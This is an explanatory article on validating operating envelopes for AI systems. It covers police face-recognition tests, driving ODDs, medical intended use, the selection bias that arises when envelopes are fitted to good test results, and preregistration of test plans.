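# Validating operating envelopes for AI deployment that were drawn after testing

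## What an operating envelope is and how one comes to be drawn after testing

An operating envelope is the stated set of conditions under which people may use a system, with a rule for deciding whether a given case falls inside it. Makers of driverless cars, medical software and other AI systems state such limits because almost no system works well everywhere. For example, a car might be allowed to drive itself only on certain streets and in dry weather, and a program that reads skin images might be used only on moles of a certain size. Developers often set these limits after testing, to fit the conditions in which the system did well, and then cite the same tests as proof that it is safe in those conditions.

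### A police test of face recognition

Live facial recognition compares faces from a street camera with a watchlist and raises an alert when a similarity score passes a threshold. In 2022 the National Physical Laboratory, the UK's measurement institute, tested NEC's Neoface V4, the software that the London and South Wales police used. Mansfield (2023) reported the results in *Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study*. The laboratory sent 405 volunteers past the cameras at five police deployments, about 4,000 times in all. It then replayed the footage against about 178,000 custody photographs of other people, at five thresholds.

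| Threshold | Volunteers correctly recognised when on the watchlist | Passes with a false match | People falsely matched | Of whom Black |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.56 | 94% | 1.15% | 33 | 22 |
| 0.58 | 88% | 0.48% | 15 | 11 |
| 0.60 | 85% | 0.25% | 6 | 4 |
| 0.60, face detection adjusted | 89% | 0.30% | 7 | 3 |
| 0.62 | 82% | 0.05% | 1 | 1 |
| 0.64 | 79% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Black volunteers made 29% of the passes. Mansfield found that they accounted for a disproportionate share of the false matches at settings of 0.56 and 0.58, and that the imbalance was statistically significant. He found no significant imbalance at 0.60 and above, judged the system equitable between groups at those settings, and recommended using them where operationally possible. The Metropolitan Police kept using the system and cited the lack of significant bias at 0.6 or higher, according to Biometric Update's *Police claims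 on live facial recognition bias not supported by facts*. The force's website presents the laboratory's study as its evidence on performance.

The restriction was reasonable, but there is little evidence of how the system performs within it. The finding of no bias at 0.60 rests on seven people, none of them White. Under the study's criteria, performance is equitable if the difference between groups is not statistically significant, and with seven people only a very large difference could be significant. Biometric Update reports that Pete Fussey, a British professor, argued that the sample was too small to support the police's claim. The figures also change easily. After seeing its first results, the laboratory adjusted the face-detection settings, reran the same footage, and took its headline recognition rate of 89% from the second run. Between the two runs, the Black share of the people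 falsely matched went from four in six to three in seven.

Street use has since provided a little more evidence. In the year to September 2025 the system wrongly flagged ten people in London, eight of them Black, according to the BBC's *No arrests from false facial recognition alerts* (2025). The force replied that the sample was very small and the imbalance not statistically significant. Without the ethnic make-up of the crowds and watchlists, we can't tell from these figures whether the system is more likely to wrongly flag Black people. But the force's objection to a sample of ten applies equally to the original claim, which was based on seven people.

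### Terms that limit a claim

Engineers of self-driving cars call the envelope an operational design domain, or ODD. SAE International's *J3016* (2021), the standard that sorts driving automation into levels, defines it as the operating conditions under which a system or feature is "specifically designed to function". These include weather, geography, time of day, and features of the road and traffic. One example in the standard is a vehicle that drives only inside a military base, in daylight, and at no more than 25 mph. The definition describes what the designers intended, so a maker can write an ODD before testing anything. *Setting AI in context* (2022) notes that proposals differ over what an ODD must list, but states that nobody can guarantee a system's behaviour outside one.

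The medical counterpart of an operating envelope is intended use, a device maker's statement of what the device is for, on which patients, by which users and with which equipment. MelaFind, a camera and computer that classified pigmented skin lesions, received US approval in 2011. The FDA's *Summary of Safety and Effectiveness Data* (2011) limits its use to dermatologists trained to use it, and to lesions between 2 and 22 millimetres across, on unbroken skin, more than a centimetre from the eye. It excludes lesions on the palms, on the soles and under the nails.

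"Operating envelope" is a broader term than "operational design domain" (ODD). NIST, the US standards institute, has proposed an Operating Envelope Specification for automated driving. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) proposes extending the ODD to AI systems in general, and objects that most audits examine a system's general properties without considering its operational envelope.

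All three terms limit the claim a developer makes about a system. *Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles* (2024) formally defines the ODD as a subset of the wider operational domain, specified by statements about attributes such as rainfall or road type. If E is that subset, the claim changes from "this system rarely fails" to "within E, this system fails at no more than a given rate". The claim covers nothing outside E, so shrinking E is both useful and tempting because it leaves the developer with less to prove.

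The wording of the limits needs care. The police recommendation's only condition is a threshold of "0.60 or above", so it also allows use at winter dusk and on masked faces. The test covered neither, because the laboratory filmed on five bright, sunny days and left out volunteers' photographs with facemasks. In *Defining the operating environment*, practical guidance from a safety programme at the University of York, Hawkins warns that conditions missing from an ODD may escape the assurance process and produce unforeseen hazards. Users must also be able to tell, when they use the system, whether a case falls within the limits. MelaFind's limits exclude lesions that contain a scar or fibrosis from earlier injury, but a dermatologist deciding whether to biopsy cannot always see such tissue. In the main trial, pathologists found it in eleven lesions only after the biopsy.

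A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Ryan and McDermid's *Will the real Operating Domain please stand up?* quotes the standard definition, which requires the argument to hold "for a specific application in a specific operating environment", so the envelope is part of what the safety case has to prove. For driving, *Towards an Operational Design Domain That Supports the Safety Argumentation* explains that the ODD limits the scope of both the safety case and the testing, but that the argument is complete only if the maker can also ensure that the vehicle will not leave its ODD.

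Regulators now rely on this pairing. On 24 June 2026, a United Nations forum adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless systems and built it around a safety case, as Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports. According to the law firm Sidley, the draft rules require the safety case to show that the system has been sufficiently validated for its intended scope, and they stress a defined operational design domain (ODD).

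### Where envelopes come from

Many envelopes come from design and hazard analysis, before anyone tests the finished system. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (2026) describes this as the traditional route, in which experts in the field write the ODD by hand early in development. They reason from what they know of the machine. Hawkins gives two examples, a camera that works poorly when bright sun strikes it at an oblique angle and a car whose stopping distance grows on water or ice. An engineer can write down both limits without road testing.

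For other envelopes, the developer tests the system under a wide range of conditions and excludes those where it fails. A post hoc envelope is one whose boundary someone chose after seeing test results from the conditions it covers. Software can also draw such a boundary by fitting it to recorded data. Hawkins similarly advises that developers who cannot demonstrate enough safety within the conditions they first defined may need to restrict those conditions further. The advice is sound, but it leaves open which data should then support the narrower claim.

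In practice, developers often combine the two routes over repeated rounds. Hawkins suggests starting with a coarse ODD and adding detail as operating experience shows where a sensor is sensitive. Ryan and McDermid propose that engineers design a machine-learning component around a domain written by people, probe the trained model to find where it works, and refine the written domain to match, though they say they do not know how feasible the probing is. The police threshold is also a mixed case, because 0.60 was already the manufacturer's default and became a recommended minimum as a result of the laboratory's tests. A reviewer of a mixed envelope should ask, for each limit, when its author wrote it and which results the author had seen by then.

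AI developers commonly draw the boundary from test results because a system's behaviour is hard to specify in advance. Engineers in older industries build to a specification and can say beforehand how the parts will behave. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) points out that AI developers discover what a system can do after training it, and that what they learn from evaluation and stress tests keeps changing the scope of the assurance work. It is also hard to predict where a trained model will fail. Ryan and McDermid observe that fog and rain, which make driving harder for people, do not necessarily cause an image classifier the same problems. They also show a classifier that mistook street art on a building for a bus, an error that a hazard analysis would probably not have anticipated.

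Testing is meant to show where a system fails, and a developer should act on the findings. A police force that had read Mansfield's results and then chose a threshold of 0.56 would have had little defence. Raising the threshold from 0.56 to 0.64 cuts correct recognitions from 94% to 79%, but the force can weigh that trade-off openly.

### What the old results cannot measure

Test results that were used to draw an envelope tend to overstate how safe the system is inside it. The number of failures in a test depends on how the system truly behaves and also on luck, such as which pedestrians walked by or which patients came in. A developer who keeps the conditions with few failures will keep some where the system only got lucky, and that luck does not carry over into use. Restricting use after a failure may be right, but the developer cannot measure safety inside the envelope from those results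 alone. The size of the overstatement depends on how many envelopes the developer could have chosen and how much data lay behind each.

Some conclusions hold no matter who was in the sample. With other settings unchanged, a higher face-match threshold accepts no match that a lower one would reject, so raising it cannot add false matches. The claim that the errors remaining above 0.60 fall evenly on all groups does not follow from how the threshold works, so it needs its own data.

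The failure rate is the probability that one run, trip or patient case inside the envelope ends in the failure that the test counts. For the police cameras, a case is one scanned face and the failure is a false alert. Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025) gives a rate of 0.0003%, or ten people in more than three million faces. That figure is an estimate from one year's deployments, because the underlying probability can't be observed directly.

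An upper confidence bound is a value computed from test data that falls below the true failure rate with at most a stated probability, such as 5%. In the row for 0.64, the laboratory saw no false matches in about 4,000 passes, and Mansfield's summary gives the rate as identically zero. If the true rate were p, the chance of 4,000 independent passes without a false match would be (1 − p)^4000, which equals 5% when p is about 0.075%. The 95% upper confidence bound is therefore 0.075%, or one false match in roughly 1,300 passes. That bound is too low, because the same 405 people walked by about ten times each and some faces are more prone to false matches than others. If people are the unit instead of passes, the bound rises to about one person in 135. Both figures apply to the laboratory's watchlist, which was far larger than any the police had used, and both assume that someone picked 0.64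 before seeing that it produced no false matches.

Held-out data are test data that influenced neither the system nor the boundary of its envelope. MelaFind's maker developed its algorithm in five studies and tested it in a sixth, with 1,632 usable lesions. The sixth study aimed to show, with 95% confidence, that the device caught at least 95% of melanomas among lesions that dermatologists had not already diagnosed as melanoma. Innolitics, a medical-software consultancy, lists the result as 98.3%, with a lower confidence bound of 95.1%, so the device passed by a tenth of a percentage point. The trial's entry criteria closely match the limits in the approval, and the pathologists who excluded lesions did not know the device's results. If the company had excluded the kinds of lesions the device got wrong after seeing its errors, the sixth study would still have been held out from the algorithm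 but not from the envelope.

### The order of the work

The developer first writes down the envelope, including the rule for deciding what is inside it and the failure that will count against it. The developer then tests it on data that had no part in drawing the boundary. In use, a person or an automatic monitor has to watch the boundary, because a low failure rate inside the envelope is no protection during an undetected exit, when the system operates outside the envelope without the system or the operator detecting it. Hawkins therefore asks makers of autonomous vehicles to show that the vehicle drives safely within the defined conditions, detects when they no longer hold, and then reaches a safe state. The developer bases the safety case on all of this evidence. A developer who has already tested widely and drawn the boundary around the good results can still follow this order by using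 the old results as the reason for the envelope and testing it on data collected from then on.

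## How far a region chosen for its good results overstates safety

Suppose a developer tests a delivery robot in 40 conditions, such as dry pavement by day or wet grass at dusk, with 50 runs in each. Unknown to the developer, the robot has a 4% chance of failing on each run, whatever the condition. The 2,000 runs produce about 80 failures. The developer then defines the operating envelope as the conditions that had no failures.

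Suppose 40 conditions each have a true failure rate of 4% and are tested 50 times. Each has a 0.96^50, or about 13%, chance of showing no failures, so about five of the 40 will show none by luck. Those five have 250 clean runs between them, and solving (1 − p)^250 = 5% gives a 95% upper confidence bound of 1.2% on their failure rate. Their true rate is still 4%. Another 250 runs in the same five conditions would produce about 10 failures on average, and the chance of seeing none is about 1 in 27,000.

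Because the developer chose the envelope by its results, a bound computed this way falls below the true rate whenever two or more conditions show no failures. This happens about 97% of the time, but should happen at most 5% of the time. Patra and Jha (2026) explain in *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* that a 95% interval no longer has 95% coverage if an analyst picks it from many candidates only because it excluded zero. Müller, Bornkamp and colleagues (2026), in *Data-driven controlled subgroup selection in clinical trials*, repeat an older comparison to a gambler who writes "first past the post" on the betting slip and collects whichever horse wins.

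This error is selection bias. It occurs alongside regression to the mean, the tendency of extreme results to move back towards the average on a retest. On the retest, the failure rate rises from 0% to 4% in the five chosen conditions and falls from about 4.6% to 4% in the 35 rejected ones. A developer who adjusts the robot and retests the rejected conditions will probably see fewer failures even if the adjustment did nothing.

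### When the conditions really differ

Real conditions seldom carry equal risk. Suppose the robot fails on 1% of runs in 20 of the conditions and on 7% in the other 20, so the average is still 4%. On average, 12.1 of the safer conditions and 0.5 of the riskier ones will show no failures, about 12.6 in total. Their true failure rate averages about 1.25%, so selecting them cuts the risk per run by more than two thirds. But the roughly 630 failure-free runs give an upper bound of 0.47%, and the true rate is 2.6 times as high. Repeating those runs would produce about eight failures on average.

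If the developer had used engineering knowledge to choose the 20 safer conditions before testing, the same tests would have given about 10 failures in 1,000 runs and a bound of 1.7%. This bound is higher than 0.47%, but it applies to an envelope that is larger and slightly safer.

A developer could rightly say that narrowing the envelope makes the robot in this example safer, because it removes conditions in which the robot failed and adds none. But that doesn't make the 0.47% figure accurate, and whoever decides how many robots to release, or whether each needs a human attendant, will rely on it.

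Narrowing the envelope doesn't always make the system safer either. When all conditions fail at 4%, the developer gives up 35 of them and the robot still fails at 4% in the rest. If some conditions are tested more than others, narrowing can even raise the average failure rate. Suppose the developer ran the robot 200 times in each of the 20 safer conditions, because they are common, and only five times in each of the riskier ones. A safer condition now has a 13% chance of showing no failures, and a riskier one has a 70% chance. About 17 conditions show no failures, but 14 of them are riskier ones that were tested too little, so the average failure rate across the 17 is 6%.

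Exclusion can also harm people the product would have helped. *A Critical Examination of Subgroup Analyses* recounts how a 1978 report suggested that aspirin did not prevent strokes in women who had had a transient ischaemic attack, a brief stroke-like episode. The trial had 585 patients, 179 of them women. Based on the trial's results, the FDA approved aspirin for this use in men only and did not include women until 1998.

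A low average can also hide a bad condition inside the envelope. In the example with equal testing, there is a 42% chance that at least one of the 7% conditions shows no failures in testing and is included. Müller and colleagues study a similar problem in drug trials, where a company wants to identify patients who are safe enough to go without monitoring after a dose. They require every type of patient in the chosen group to meet the safety threshold, because a particular patient's risk can't be determined from the group average.

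### What makes the overstatement larger

*How much does your data exploration overfit?* (Russo and Zou, 2015) gives an upper limit on the overstatement that comes from selecting the best results. If an analyst ranks m estimates whose true values are all equal and reports the average of the top m₀, the expected overstatement is at most σ√(2 ln(m/m₀)), where σ measures the noise in each estimate. Picking the best of 400 candidates instead of the best of 40 raises this limit by only about 27%. Because σ is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of runs, four times as many runs in each condition halve the limit.

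The two often change together, because a developer with a fixed set of results gets more candidates by cutting the results into smaller pieces. The table shows different ways of dividing the same 2,000 runs, which have a true failure rate of 4% everywhere.

| How the developer divides 2,000 runs | Conditions with no failures | Clean runs | Naive 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 conditions of 100 runs | usually none | – | – |
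| 40 conditions of 50 runs | about 5 | 250 | 1.2% |
| 100 conditions of 20 runs | about 44 | 880 | 0.34% |
| 200 conditions of 10 runs | about 133 | 1,330 | 0.22% |

With 200 conditions, the developer can state a bound that is one eighteenth of the true rate and still keep two thirds of the conditions. A reviewer might mistake the finer division for more careful work.

Real differences between conditions reduce the bias, because the same conditions then tend to score best regardless of chance. Russo and Zou simulated 1,000 estimates, only one of which had a real effect, and found that the bias fell as that effect grew stronger. The bias is worst when many candidates are nearly equal, as in rankings of AI models. *SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) examined results for 173 models on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 software tasks, and estimated that luck had added 0.9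 percentage points to the leaders' score of 79.2%. The top score rose 13 times in 2025, seven of those times by less than 0.9 points. To check their method, Xu and colleagues ranked models on half the tasks of each of 14 benchmarks and rescored them on the other half. The top model's first score was off by 2.38 points on average.

Candidates that resemble each other add less bias than independent ones. *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (Yang and Chen, 2026) starts from a case in which Meta privately tested 27 variants of its Llama 4 model and released the best. Variants of one model tend to make the same mistakes, so in the paper's scenarios, 27 variants needed the same correction as 5 to 19 independent ones. Similarly, speed limits of 30 and 31 mph give almost the same envelope, so trying both adds little bias. Trying a rainfall limit as well adds more,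 because it sorts the runs in a new way.

The last influence is how much freedom the developer has in defining the conditions. A developer who records ten yes-or-no properties of each run, and may require, forbid or ignore each one, can write 3^10 = 59,049 different envelopes. One who may keep any subset of 40 conditions has about a trillion to choose from. All of these are candidate envelopes, meaning envelopes the developer could have chosen, including any considered and rejected. The developer also chooses which properties to use and how to define them. *Divisi* (2025), which presents a tool for finding subgroups in data, reports that its users saw how much the results could depend on which variables they included and how they grouped the values. For example, a failure just before sunset may be inside or outside the envelope depending on whether "dusk" begins at sunset or half an hour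 earlier.

### Looks at the data that nobody recorded

Correcting statistically for the number of candidate envelopes requires knowing that number, and a log of the envelopes that a developer formally tested will usually understate it. Gelman and Loken (2013) explain why in *The garden of forking paths*, which is about psychology research. A result can have had many chances to look good even when researchers truthfully say in its defense, as psychologists often do, that they ran only one analysis. They would have run a different, equally reasonable analysis if the data had come out differently.

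An engineer who tests only one envelope can still overstate its safety if she drew it after seeing the failures. Suppose she watches recordings of a robot's failures, notices that several happened on wet ground at night, and excludes wet nights because headlights reflect off puddles. If the failures had clustered at dawn, she would have excluded dawn because low sun blinds the camera, and if they had clustered near schools, she would have excluded schools because children move unpredictably. Each reason is sound, and she would have believed whichever one she gave. Her log lists one candidate, but the bias in her result depends on all the envelopes she might have drawn. In *The problems with p-values are not just with p-values* (2016), Gelman argues that the same is true of research in general. Knowing how many analyses someone did isn't enough, because a valid calculation also depends on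 what they would have done with other data.

A developer can overstate safety in this way without being dishonest. Gelman and Loken regret the terms "fishing" and "p-hacking" because researchers who know that they didn't search on purpose conclude that they don't have the problem. For the same reason, a reviewer learns little by asking a developer how many envelopes they tried, and more by asking what they would have excluded if the failures had occurred elsewhere.

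Developers can use some kinds of data to draw the envelope without biasing the safety estimate. Russo and Zou show that the bias depends on how much the choice reflects the noise in the reported results, and that a choice made independently of those results causes none. For example, a developer who limits the robot to dry pavements because most customers live near them is using data on customers rather than failures. A limit based on how often the camera image is too dark to use also causes no bias, provided that the developer set it without knowing which dark runs ended in failure. Dark images and failures may well be correlated, but that is a real difference between conditions and will still be there on a retest.

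### Star signs and stroke trials

Medical researchers have long known this problem from subgroup analysis, which is used to identify the kinds of patient who benefit from a treatment. The best-known demonstration comes from ISIS-2, a 1980s trial that gave aspirin or a placebo to about 17,000 people with suspected heart attacks. Peto (2011), in *Current misconception 3*, describes an analysis that divided the patients by the 12 astrological birth signs and combined the signs in which aspirin seemed least promising.

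| Birth sign | Deaths within a month, aspirin | Deaths within a month, placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Libra or Gemini | 150 | 147 |
| All other signs | 654 | 869 |
| All patients | 804 of 8,587 | 1,016 of 8,600 |

In one very large trial, aspirin appeared useless for people born under Libra or Gemini but seemed to halve the death rate among Capricorns. Someone who drew an envelope for aspirin from these results would exclude Libra and Gemini and report a quarter fewer deaths among everyone else, compared with a fifth fewer in the whole trial. The exaggeration is small because the trial was so large and only two of the twelve signs were excluded. Denying the excluded patients a drug that saves lives would be a much worse error.

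Small changes in the analysis also change the pattern. A table from the EBCTCG, an international group that pools breast cancer trials, gives a second example from ISIS-1, a trial of the heart drug atenolol. When deaths were counted up to the day after treatment began, the benefit seemed concentrated in patients born under Leo, who had 71% fewer deaths, compared with 30% fewer overall. When deaths were counted up to day seven, only patients born under Scorpio showed a significant benefit.

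Groups have failed on retest even when there was a good reason to expect a difference, as a developer might say there is for wet roads but not for star signs. *The hazards of chasing subgroups in neutral stroke trials* (Bath, Howard and Hacke, 2025) follows five stroke treatments that showed no overall benefit but seemed to work in one group of patients. In each case researchers ran a second trial in that group. Four of these trials found no significant benefit, and the sponsors of the other stopped it early and never published it. The five were chosen as illustrations and don't give a failure rate, but Bath and colleagues know of no stroke trial in which the approach worked.

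One of the five had unusually strong support. Glyceryl trinitrate, a drug that lowers blood pressure, seemed to halve the odds of a poor outcome in patients treated within six hours. The researchers had planned the comparison by treatment time in advance, and they had a biological explanation, evidence from animals and a promising pilot trial. But the early group had only 271 of about 4,000 patients, and the comparison was one of 15 between subgroups. With 15 independent comparisons and no real differences, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95^15, or 54%. In the second trial, with 1,149 patients, the odds of a poor outcome were 25% higher on the drug, a difference that could have been due to chance.

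### Signs of a boundary fitted to noise

A jagged boundary is a reason to suspect that the envelope reflects chance. Most physical causes of failure also affect neighbouring conditions, so a robot that copes with light and heavy rain should cope with moderate rain. In the 40-condition example, the five clean conditions are scattered at random, and an envelope made from them would allow some speeds and forbid others in between. Small separate regions are also suspect, because a condition with ten runs can easily come out clean by chance.

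Some boundaries have no physical or clinical reason to be where they are. The trial of the stroke drug piracetam was designed to compare patients treated before and after six hours. The drug showed no benefit in the early group, but patients treated within seven hours seemed to do better, and the sponsor designed the next trial around seven hours. Bath and colleagues object that nobody explained why seven hours was more plausible than six. They also ask why the treatment should fail outside the chosen group, and a reason for that is harder to invent. A good reason is necessary but doesn't prove much, as the glyceryl trinitrate case showed. It is stronger evidence if someone wrote it down before seeing the failures.

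A boundary fitted to noise also moves when someone redraws it from a different part of the data. In the 40-condition example with equal failure rates, about 14 conditions are clean in their first 25 runs. Of those, 36% are clean in their next 25 runs, the same share as among conditions that had a failure in the first 25, so the first half of the data doesn't help predict the second. When half the conditions fail at 1% and half at 7%, the shares are 67% and 29%, so the boundary partly reflects real differences. Neher and Wolfson (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Data-Driven Discovery of Differential Performance*, warn that small or highly specific groups reproduce less well across such splits, and recommend checking whether a pattern survives when the analyst drops the smallest groups or changes the model. They searched for groups of heart attack patients in whom six mortality models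 performed differently. Age, sex, blood pressure and the severity of heart failure kept appearing, as one would expect if the differences were real.

Another check is to shuffle the 80 failures at random among the 2,000 runs, which leaves about five of the 40 conditions clean each time. Finding five clean conditions in the real results is therefore no better than chance, while 12 or 13 would be hard to explain by luck. *Measurement Under Selection* (Repantis, Gawde and Singh, 2026) applies a similar check to a language model's errors and then retests whatever passes on separate questions. On samples from two public benchmarks, a search program found groups of questions with high error rates, but none of the 48 properties tested passed the shuffling check. The samples had 150 and 115 questions, so few that, by the paper's calculation, a real difference of 15 percentage points would have been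 confirmed less than one time in ten. A boundary that fails the check may therefore still be real, and a developer who has a physical reason for it can keep it as a precaution while collecting more data.

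## Fixing the envelope and the test plan in writing

Before testing the delivery robot again in its five failure-free conditions, the developer has to write down a test plan and a boundary that other people can apply. Otherwise, the developer can adjust either one to fit the results.

### A boundary that other people can apply

Whether a case is inside the envelope must depend only on what someone can observe before the system acts. "Pavements the robot can handle" fails this requirement, because nobody knows whether the robot can handle a pavement until it has tried. An envelope can also depend on outcomes in less obvious ways. Suppose it requires the software to estimate the robot's position to within 20 centimetres, and the software logs that margin of error throughout the run. A robot that is about to drive off a kerb may well lose its position first, so the rule would move some runs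 outside the envelope just before they failed. Classifying each run only by the reading at departure avoids this. A run that starts on dry pavement still counts if rain begins partway through, since the same will happen on real deliveries.

Two people with the same readings should also agree on whether a situation is inside the envelope. ASAM, an association of car makers and suppliers, has proposed *OpenODD*, a computer language for ODDs. The language must classify every situation as inside or outside the ODD, and its users must give a unit for each measured quantity. One example defines heavy rain as rain falling faster than 5 mm an hour in drops more than 1 mm across.

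The developer also needs a default for conditions the definition doesn't mention. As *Toward an Agricultural Operational Design Domain* (2025) explains, OpenODD lets developers choose between a permissive mode, in which anything unmentioned is inside, and a restrictive mode, in which it is outside. They can make the choice for the whole definition or for one attribute. ASAM warns that a permissive definition with no lane width would admit a lane 1.5 metres wide, which few ordinary vehicles could use. *Formalizing Operational Design Domains with the Pkl Language* (2025) considers only restrictive definitions. Restrictive is the better default for a claim that rests on test results, because a test probably didn't cover a condition the developer forgot to mention.

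A restrictive default can't help with a property that nobody thought to record. *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues, 2023) uses the term "novelty" for data that fall inside an ODD as written but would fall outside it if the ODD included one more parameter. A dry pavement covered in loose leaves might be a novelty for the robot. If the robot fails there during the test, the failure counts. The developer can then add a rule about leaves, but the new boundary needs a new test.

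A case with a missing reading at departure should count as outside the envelope, because an operator in service could not confirm that it was inside. If a robot departs inside the envelope, then falls into a canal and its log is lost, the run still counts as a failure inside the envelope. For borderline values, the developer can set the working limit a little inside the real one. If the limit is 5 mm of rain an hour and the gauge is accurate to 0.5 mm, admitting only readings up to 4.5 mm keeps out rain above the limit. The test should still include cases close to the boundary. Kaakai and colleagues require correct behaviour at the edges of the ODD and at its corners, where several parameters reach their limits together.

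Each exclusion needs a written reason. Kaakai and colleagues describe software for aircraft takeoffs whose designers exclude runways below sea level because they have too little training data from such runways. More data might remove that reason, which is different from having seen the software fail there. A reader who sees only "altitude at least 0 feet" can't tell which reason applies.

The developer should also state the coverage, which is the share of the intended operation that falls inside the envelope. Five of 40 conditions could account for most of the deliveries or almost none. If coverage is very low, the claim may be true but of little use, and operators may be tempted to go beyond the limits.

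### Lists, boxes and regions fitted to data

The simplest written boundary is a list of allowed attributes, such as "pavement, dry, daylight". Car makers often organise these attributes in a classification tree to help their tests cover every branch, though *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) argues that a complex ODD needs more general structures. If the attributes are numerical, the list becomes a box with a minimum and maximum for each. A box is easy to check, but it allows every combination of values within its limits. If the developer tested the robot at 6 km/h in dry weather and at 2 km/h in heavy rain, a box that contains both also contains 6 km/h in heavy rain. A box with ten numerical attributes has 1,024 corners, and few developers will test them all.

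A convex region can exclude such corners by limiting combinations of conditions, for example by requiring that the speed in km/h plus the rainfall in mm an hour be no more than 8. But a convex region contains the straight line between any two of its points, so it can't have a hole. A robot that works in daylight, and at night with headlamps, may have trouble only at dusk, yet any convex region that contains the brightness of day and of night also contains that of dusk. The same problem arises when software draws the convex hull, the smallest convex region around a set of recorded conditions, because the hull fills gaps where there are no data.

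Johann Christensen and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center offer a more flexible boundary in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*. Their software starts from recorded conditions that the developer has marked as inside or outside the ODD. Each is a point with coordinates such as altitude and speed. The software sets some inside points aside, merges duplicates among the rest, and places a kernel, a smooth bump, on each remaining inside point xᵢ. The height of that kernel at another condition x is

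αᵢ(x) = exp(−½ (x − xᵢ)ᵀ Σᵢ⁻¹ (x − xᵢ))

This equals 1 at xᵢ and falls towards 0 with distance. The matrix Σᵢ controls the width, which the software bases on the gaps between neighbouring points, with narrower kernels around isolated points. It then combines all the kernels into one affinity score:

α(x) = 1 − ∏ᵢ (1 − αᵢ(x))

If two kernels have heights of 0.6 and 0.5 at x and the others are close to 0, the affinity is 1 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. A condition is inside the ODD if its affinity reaches a threshold, ζ. Points that the developer marked as outside must have an affinity of at most ξ, which is lower than ζ. If any exceed ξ, the software finds the one with the highest affinity, shrinks the kernel that contributes most to it, and repeats this until no outside point exceeds ξ.

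The researchers tried the method on data for a system that advises pilots to climb or descend to avoid a collision. They removed situations in which two aircraft were within 300 feet of each other vertically and no more than eight seconds from their closest approach. The convex hull of the remaining data wrongly admitted 54.7% of new points from this gap. The kernel boundary admitted 4.2%, which fell to 0.55% when the software also had points from the gap marked as outside.

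The software chooses the threshold ζ using the inside points it set aside. Suppose there are 199 and the developer accepts a 5% chance of wrongly excluding a condition that belongs inside. The software ranks the 199 points by affinity and sets ζ to the tenth lowest score. A future inside point from the same source then has at most a 10 in 200, or 5%, chance of scoring below ζ.

As Christensen and colleagues state, this guarantee covers only wrongful exclusion. It doesn't measure how often the system fails inside the boundary, because the calibration never uses the system's failures. Suppose the robot fails on 4% of runs under all conditions, and the developer enters the conditions of all 2,000 runs as inside points. The guarantee will hold, but the robot will still fail on 4% of runs inside the boundary. Marking the 80 failed runs as outside points would not help, because this would exclude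 only small areas around those failures, and the next failures would occur elsewhere. The calibration points don't count as held-out data for a safety test either, since they helped to set the boundary.

The 5% also applies only to conditions like those in the records, not to everything the designers intended. In the collision data, whose true ODD the researchers knew, a boundary with a 10% limit on wrongful exclusion left out 41% of the test points that belonged inside, because the recorded data never reached large parts of the ODD. Christensen and colleagues present their boundary as one piece of evidence in a wider safety case, and leave proving that the system is safe inside it to separate work. A developer who uses such a boundary has to publish the exact file and program that compute it, because nobody can check 622,110 kernels by eye.

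### What goes into the plan

Preregistration is a dated, unalterable record of the claim, the test and the analysis, made before anyone sees the test data. Medical researchers routinely register their trials, as did the maker of IDx-DR, a program that screens photographs of the eye for diabetic damage. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) adapts the practice to experiments on language models, and much of its template also applies to an envelope test.

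The plan first identifies the frozen system. Vaccaro asks for the model's exact version, its settings and the full text of every prompt. A general name such as "GPT-4" is not enough, because a provider can change a model without changing its name. For a robot, the equivalents are the software version, the maps and the sensors. The plan then sets out the membership rule and the definition of failure, including who judges doubtful cases. For example, it must specify in advance whether it counts as a failure when an attendant grabs the robot just before it hits a child.

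The tolerated failure rate should depend on the harm a failure does, not on the rate the system seems likely to achieve. This rate and the acceptable chance of approving a system that is too dangerous determine how many runs the test needs and how many failures it can allow. The sampling plan specifies where the runs come from, since 500 runs on one quiet street would satisfy most membership rules. A stopping rule fixes when the test ends, so the developer can't stop after a lucky stretch.

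The test plan needs a rule for unusable cases because discarding a few can change the result. If a test allows one failure and a developer discards two of three failures because of a faulty camera, a fail becomes a pass. For the same reason, Vaccaro asks researchers to decide in advance how they will handle missing or malformed answers.

The developer should also list the candidate envelopes it examined and the data each was based on. Vaccaro asks how many versions of a prompt a researcher tried before registering one, and adds that trying fifteen is not misconduct. Earlier candidates don't bias a test on new runs, but the list helps a reviewer judge how far to discount the old results and which runs can't count as new.

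The last entry in the plan states what happens after a failed test. Without this entry, the developer can run the test again. If each attempt has a 4% chance of approving an unacceptable robot, the chance of approving it within two attempts is nearly 8%.

### PREP-Eval and changes to the plan

*PREP-Eval* (Carro, Burnell and colleagues, 2026) sets out a six-phase protocol for AI evaluations with preregistration built in. In the first three phases, the evaluators define their goals and success criteria, choose methods and an analysis, and write a project plan, which they register in a time-stamped repository. They run pilot tests and collect data in the fourth phase, and analyze the data in the fifth. In the sixth, they draw conclusions and register a final report that documents and explains every departure from the plan.

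Carro and colleagues consider departures "completely acceptable" if the evaluators can explain them clearly. Evaluators may return to an earlier phase at any time, and in the first step of the analysis phase they may look through the data, revise the analysis plan and apply new exclusion rules, provided that they document the changes. This is sensible when the aim is to learn what a system can do, but it is too loose for a test that decides whether an envelope is safe enough. Even an honest, well-explained exclusion can remove the failures that would have changed the verdict, as when the engineer excluded wet nights after watching the robot fail on them.

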